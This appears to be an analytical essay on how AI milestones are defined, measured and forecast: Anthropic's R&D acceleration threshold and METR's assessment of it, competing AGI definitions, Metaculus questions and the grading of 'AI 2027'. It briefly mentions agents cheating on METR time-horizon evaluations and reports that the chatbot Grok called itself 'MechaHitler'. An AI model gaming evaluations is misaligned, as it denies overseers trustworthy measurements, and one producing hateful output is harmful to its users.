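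Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. The policy's threshold for AI research is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development, which is met if the pace doubles and stays doubled. If an index of model capability used to rise by 10 points a year, it would have to rise by about 20 points a year, and one unusually good model would not be enough.

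This test doesn't require any agent to work alone. A thousand researchers with very good AI assistants could double the pace of progress even if every task they gave the assistants took under an hour. Reaching the threshold is therefore a poor sign of autonomy. It is still a sensible threshold for risk, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work however the company achieves it.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have approached the threshold of 2 times. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that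 builds better AI). That estimate leaves open whether the speed-up had reached 2 times. In the document released with a later model, Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7 times.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the figure higher, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

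The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the rate between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually low, which would make the later rate look better. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, partly because individual gains differ from company-wide gains.

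The cause of the speed-up also matters. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The speed-up is therefore close to the threshold if every cause counts, but further from it if only AI's contribution does.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. We can't tell from the data whether she is right, since 2 lies well inside the interval, so the answer depends on how we treat doubtful cases. Doubt should count against a company that wants credit for a milestone. But if a threshold exists to protect people, there is a good case for acting as soon as the company may have crossed it, as OpenAI did with Astra. Some precautions will then turn out to have been unnecessary, and a company that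 expects this may set its next threshold higher.

A developer has an incentive to read a flattering milestone generously and a burdensome threshold strictly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to 2.

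### The "AGI era" under six definitions

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said it was reasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". His remark contains no measurable criterion, so people can't argue about how far the model is above or below a threshold. One way to work out what such a remark would commit someone to is to make it more definite and then apply several published definitions.

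Aguilera Briones assesses definitions of AGI with a procedure he calls the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). He groups definitions by what they count as an achievement and scores each group on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. He then records who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who may revise it, who certifies the result, and whether outsiders can verify that result. His test case is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

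| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Position on a scale of capability, such as DeepMind's | Not certified |
| A full profile of mental abilities, as in psychological testing | Not certified |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not certified |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence that AI has replaced workers |
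| Nothing, because the term can't support a yes or no | No verdict |

The claim sounds strong because it combines two definitions. The comparison with a well-educated adult comes from the psychological approach, which requires a system to match that person across the whole range of mental abilities. The researchers who proposed this approach tested leading models and found a serious weakness in storing long-term memories. The phrase "many cognitive tasks" comes from the performance approach, which is much easier to satisfy because a system can skip whatever it does badly. Someone who hears both phrases may think the system has the full range of an adult's abilities when it has met only the easier standard.

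Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration himself, and he says that independent scorers still have to test the method. Another person might give different scores, or assign a definition that mixes two measures to a different group. The pattern in the table is less likely to change than the scores, because it follows mostly from what each definition requires. For example, a system without good long-term memory can't meet a definition that demands it.

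His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of the verdicts may have changed. The result for learning new skills relied on a competition entry that scored 24% on an earlier ARC test, and Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory retained. A capable enough system would satisfy every definition that yields a verdict. The choice of definition matters most before then, when companies have the most reason to make announcements.

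### Who should certify a milestone

The last part of Aguilera Briones's procedure applies just as well to narrower claims.

| | Research intern | Automation index | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criterion | OpenAI | Epoch AI wrote the scale | Anthropic |
| Who measured | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | Anthropic, with Claude | Anthropic, then METR |
| Outside check | None cited | None cited | METR, with access to internal data |
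| What follows from a "yes" | No stated duty | No stated duty | Duties under Anthropic's policy |

Developers have a reasonable case for measuring themselves. Only they have the work records and can see models they haven't released. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5 because METR's data included unreleased models, which an evaluator working from public releases would have missed. A company can also repeat its measurements every month. Self-reporting isn't always flattering, since OpenAI itself revealed how often its agents needed help. OpenAI says the law should require developers to track and publish such figures.

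Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argues in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the company's speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". If faster progress is dangerous, publishing the best evidence of it could increase the danger. The argument may be right even though secrecy would also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage.

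The case for having outsiders judge milestones starts with the developers' interests. Aguilera Briones compares a company that defines its own milestone to one that writes its own safety standard, which people would distrust whatever it contained. Any bias in Anthropic's judgment would be hard for readers to correct for, because its direction is hard to predict. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that progress has doubled, but crossing the threshold would bring obligations.

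METR's assessment shows how much an outsider can do with good access. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

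Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check but thinks the trade-off was right. Either way, the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR has less to gain from the answer, but METR isn't fully independent, since a company can decline to invite an evaluator back.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, needed nobody's permission. They released the expert reviews and most of the supporting records, withholding some material only because one of the papers wasn't yet public. But they could test only models that anyone can use, and only on questions that cooperative researchers were willing to share. Claims about released agents can be tested this way, and there is little reason to accept such a claim before somebody has tried to test it.

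Checking claims about work inside a company requires evaluators inside it, preferably from more than one team. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Having more than one team matters because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If two teams examined it separately and disagreed, the public would learn something important without seeing the evidence.

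An outside evaluator could supply the missing check on OpenAI's research intern milestone without OpenAI having to publish its secrets. The evaluator could draw 100 tasks at random from those that researchers expected to take a person about three days, have people who didn't request the work judge the results, and count every intervention. It could then publish the share of tasks completed with help and the share completed without it, each accurate to about ten percentage points.

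## Forecasting questions with written resolution rules

OpenAI published its fullest definition of the research intern in the same post where it declared the goal met. On a forecasting website, by contrast, whoever sets a question has to write a resolution rule, the criteria for deciding it, before anyone makes a prediction.

Written resolution rules work well when the subject is simple. Metaculus, an online platform that combines the predictions of many forecasters, asked how full Italy's gas storage would be on 15 May 2026 according to a named database. The forecasters' combined estimate was 54.7%, and the answer was 54.26%. Another question was whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved as "no". The rule concerned only what OpenAI claimed, so nobody had to decide whether GPT-5 was AGI.

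A fixed rule prevents developers from lowering the standard to announce a success, and sceptics from raising it after a system has passed. But its author has to guess which tests will still be meaningful years later. Contests close, developers stop reporting old benchmarks, and the last unmet condition may be one that nobody cares about any more. Metaculus's two best-known AI questions have become outdated in this way.

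### Four conditions from 2020

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, asked in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* when a single AI system would be able to do four things. The question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and its text described all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. The conditions have hardly changed since then, but a system that meets them would now count only as "weakly general", so the label for a result can evidently change even when the rule stays nearly the same.

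One condition is passing a Turing test, in which judges chat with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The test must be the type required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick said that GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That claim is disputable because Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the condition as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who actively try to expose the machine, which would be harder to pass than a casual chat with ordinary people.

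The system also has to score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In "the vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big", for example, "it" refers to the vase, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the box. The next condition is to reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages. Mollick credits GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition and GPT-4 with meeting the SAT one. The original rule allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Later wording omits that limit, which outsiders could hardly have checked.

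Mollick's three passes came from three different models, but the rule requires one "unified" system that can, for instance, explain its answer to an SAT problem. That requirement is probably easy to meet for the Winograd and SAT conditions, since newer models can do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

That leaves Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in an underground maze. The system has to learn the game from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms in less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and reward gets little guidance. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, without training on the game, identified the key as something to fetch but consistently failed to carry out the moves.

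GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones have finished much longer games. Yet the question was still open in late October 2026, and the cost of a test may be one reason. The full allowance of 100 hours, at four decisions a second, is 1.44 million decisions. At the roughly 3.7 cents per turn that Hu paid for Fable 5 in Pokémon, that would cost about $53,000. A good player would need far less time, but the tester doesn't know beforehand how good the model is.

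People could also disagree about whether a successful run satisfies the rule. The word "equivalent" suggests that a harness may pause the game while the model thinks, but the rule doesn't state this. It also doesn't specify whether a model that has read a walkthrough has "learned" the game, or whether the model may visit the 24 rooms over several attempts.

A developer could resolve the question without a demonstration by making a "confident credible statement" that its system meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. Greg Brockman's mention of an "AGI era" doesn't qualify because he said nothing about these conditions. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work and a high degree of autonomy. A company that uses this definition has little reason to comment on the question's conditions,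 one of which involves an Atari game.

### A model car and two old benchmarks

The companion question, about the "first general AI system", sets harder conditions, which only some humans could meet. Versions of the rule differ slightly, so the conditions below are taken from one of them, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market.

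| Condition | Present state |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges told to unmask the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| Average 90% on a question-and-answer test, with at least 75% in every subject | Average probably met; the minimum for each subject is less certain |
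| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt | Rarely tested on recent models |

The car is probably the hardest condition to meet because it depends on robotics as well as intelligence. A system that could run a company's accounts for a year would still fail without good enough robotic hands. Some critics consider the whole question too strict for that reason.

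Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled the question-and-answer test, which has 57 subjects. An agent that scored 95% in 56 of them and 70% in the other would average 94.6% but still fail, because each subject has a minimum score. That minimum also makes the condition vulnerable to the kind of faulty marking OpenAI found in coding benchmarks. If the answer key were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions in one subject, a system that gave only correct answers couldn't pass.

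Developers have little reason to run APPS because they have moved on to harder coding tests. Current models might well pass, but a forecaster has to predict both the models' ability and whether anyone will run the test.

Neither question describes anything close to an agent that works for days. Apart from the Atari game, the tasks take minutes or hours, and a system could do all eight without being able to replace most office workers.

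### The dates

The community medians, meaning the dates that the combined forecasts consider as likely to be too early as too late, have moved by different amounts over the past year:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The forecast date for the harder question moved about two and a half years earlier, while the date for the easier one moved only six weeks. Two of the easier question's conditions were probably already met in 2025, so better models could do little to move its date earlier. If the remaining obstacles are an Atari game and a disagreement about judges, the delay may be due more to testing than to the models' ability.

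The range that Metaculus displays for the easier question begins on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the forecast. The rule allows this because the resolution date is the day the successful system and its abilities became public, even if the judges reach their verdict later.

A third question is how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median is 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, superintelligence before general intelligence is an odd forecast. Perhaps forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive before AI can build a model car, which the rules for general AI require. Or perhaps many of them are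 predicting their own idea of AGI instead of what the rules describe, as critics of these questions have long suspected.

### A number, a panel or a forced choice

Other forecasters have tried to avoid conditions that become outdated so quickly. The simplest alternative is a threshold on a number that somebody else publishes. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) how long METR's best 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public.

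On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the experts had expected by December happened in 18 days.

The same groups also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. Even at the slowest of METR's published rates for the 50% horizon, one doubling every 196.5 days, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours around August 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow greatly, or doubted that METR would still be able to measure it.

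A threshold leaves little room for opinion, but whether an agent has met it can depend on whose measurement is used. Naam rounds Mythos Preview's 80% horizon to 4 hours, which would exceed all three medians for 2026, while METR's figure exceeds only the public's. The rule therefore has to name its source. It should also cover what happens if METR corrects a curve, as it did in March, or if an agent cheats so often that METR won't endorse any single number.

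The institute used a different kind of rule for AGI, which is the verdict of a panel. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. The panellists don't just follow their instincts, because the question defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
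- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree by 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 75% chance of agreement by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 on the same condition. News reports can easily omit this condition. After accounting for the 20% chance of no agreement by 2100, the experts' dates imply an overall probability that doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

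A panel can consider tests that didn't exist when the question was written, so this rule should stay useful longer than one that depends on an old benchmark. However, forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions, and those forecasts are easy to misreport. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel, describe such a mistake, which the institute later corrected. Suppose a forecaster is certain that exactly 30% of panellists will call progress "rapid". She sees no chance that a majority will, and her 30% is not the probability she gives to rapid progress.

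A third option is to describe an ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so valuable for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it.

This definition doesn't depend on any benchmark, so nobody can meet it by training on the test. But it is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the engineers alone could produce 100 units of software a month, the AI alone 110, and both together 400. If the company had to give up one, it would give up the engineers, so the AI would qualify, even though losing them would cut the company's output by almost three quarters.

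No company is likely to face this choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer. OpenAI's internal poll of its researchers is about the closest thing to evidence, but OpenAI asked them about giving up one colleague, not the whole engineering staff.

The predicted date also depends heavily on the forecasting model. The AI Futures Project originally derived the date from METR's time horizons. Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that changing one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

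### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of a question can move the date even further. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* describes a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 when they were asked when AI would outperform humans at all *tasks*, and a 50% chance by 2116 when they were asked about all *occupations*.

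An occupation consists largely of tasks. An AI that outperformed everyone at every task a bookkeeper does should also outperform bookkeepers, so the date forecast for occupations should come soon after the date for tasks, if not before it. Yet the forecasts are 69 years apart, even though both questions concern the same technology. "Occupations" may have made people think of nurses and judges, whom society might not want to replace, while "tasks" made them think of benchmarks. Treating the questions as two versions of the same one gives a median of 2073, which neither wording produced.

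Anyone who reports an "expert forecast for AGI" without quoting the question is therefore leaving out most of the information.

### Grading "AI 2027"

Forecasters can also write a detailed scenario and grade it later. "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time AI has automated coding and become superintelligent. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

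For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion at publication, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. It was at that level in October, after six months, so on a simple count it moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about 20 billion dollars a year against a predicted 18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

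The 65% depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders' choice is sensible, but it changes the forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive after 51 months, in mid-2029, and at 84% after 39 months, in mid-2028. The graders put it at about mid-2030 because they also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

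Even the numerical items needed judgement. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the forecast and 0.66 times the pace of another. The two versions differed because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The speed-up of AI research looked slow because the forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025 after a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the beginning, so the comparison showed no improvement. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) concedes that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh.

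The graders judged the predictions made in words to be mostly on pace, but several of those verdicts are debatable. In the scenario, coding agents took instructions through Slack or Teams. The graders saw no especially large use of either, but counted the spirit of the prediction as correct. Another prediction was that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except where users had provoked them. xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own, and the graders left the prediction unresolved. They admitted a clear miss on the race between companies, where they had put the leader three to nine months ahead and now estimate two months at most. Other items, such as developers having written specifications for their models' behaviour, were already true at publication, so the scenario deserves little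 credit for them.

The forecasters' timelines lengthened during 2025 and had shortened slightly by August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. The pace is harder to update without repeating the whole exercise. One reader had GPT-5.4 Pro try in March, and it estimated the pace at 70%, with a range from 60% to 80%.

The predictions for 2026 will be a harder test. A central version of the forecast puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, so the horizon would have to double about every 45 days to reach that, twice as fast as METR's fastest published trend. In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by then. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November is also 1.9, but it measures how fast a capability index rose from all causes, so the graders will have to decide whether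 the two figures are comparable.

### Betting on a list of tasks

Forecasters can avoid defining general intelligence by listing concrete tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists ten, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. One of the likelier tasks is playing Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. The rule specifies the human and the harness, which may give no more help than the one in Anthropic's stream. It is still unclear whether a model plays "as well" as a child if it takes much longer to finish the game.

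Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made a bet on such a list at the end of 2024. The question is whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Seven of them are things that capable people do:

- follow a new film and summarise it accurately
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
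- pick up almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for somebody who isn't a programmer
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all produced with little or no human help.

Even if an AI did all seven ordinary tasks, Brundage would still need one of the three prize-worthy achievements. Two of those three are matters of taste, so although the list looks very concrete, people may end up arguing over whether a novel is good enough.

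The bet runs until the end of 2027, and even the ordinary tasks leave room for dispute. GPT-6 Astra matched people at unfamiliar puzzle games, which helps Brundage's case on video games, but Fable 5 made slow progress in a Pokémon game without well-known guides. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra impressive and a genuine advance by several accounts. He also says nobody yet knows how robust its abilities are, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.
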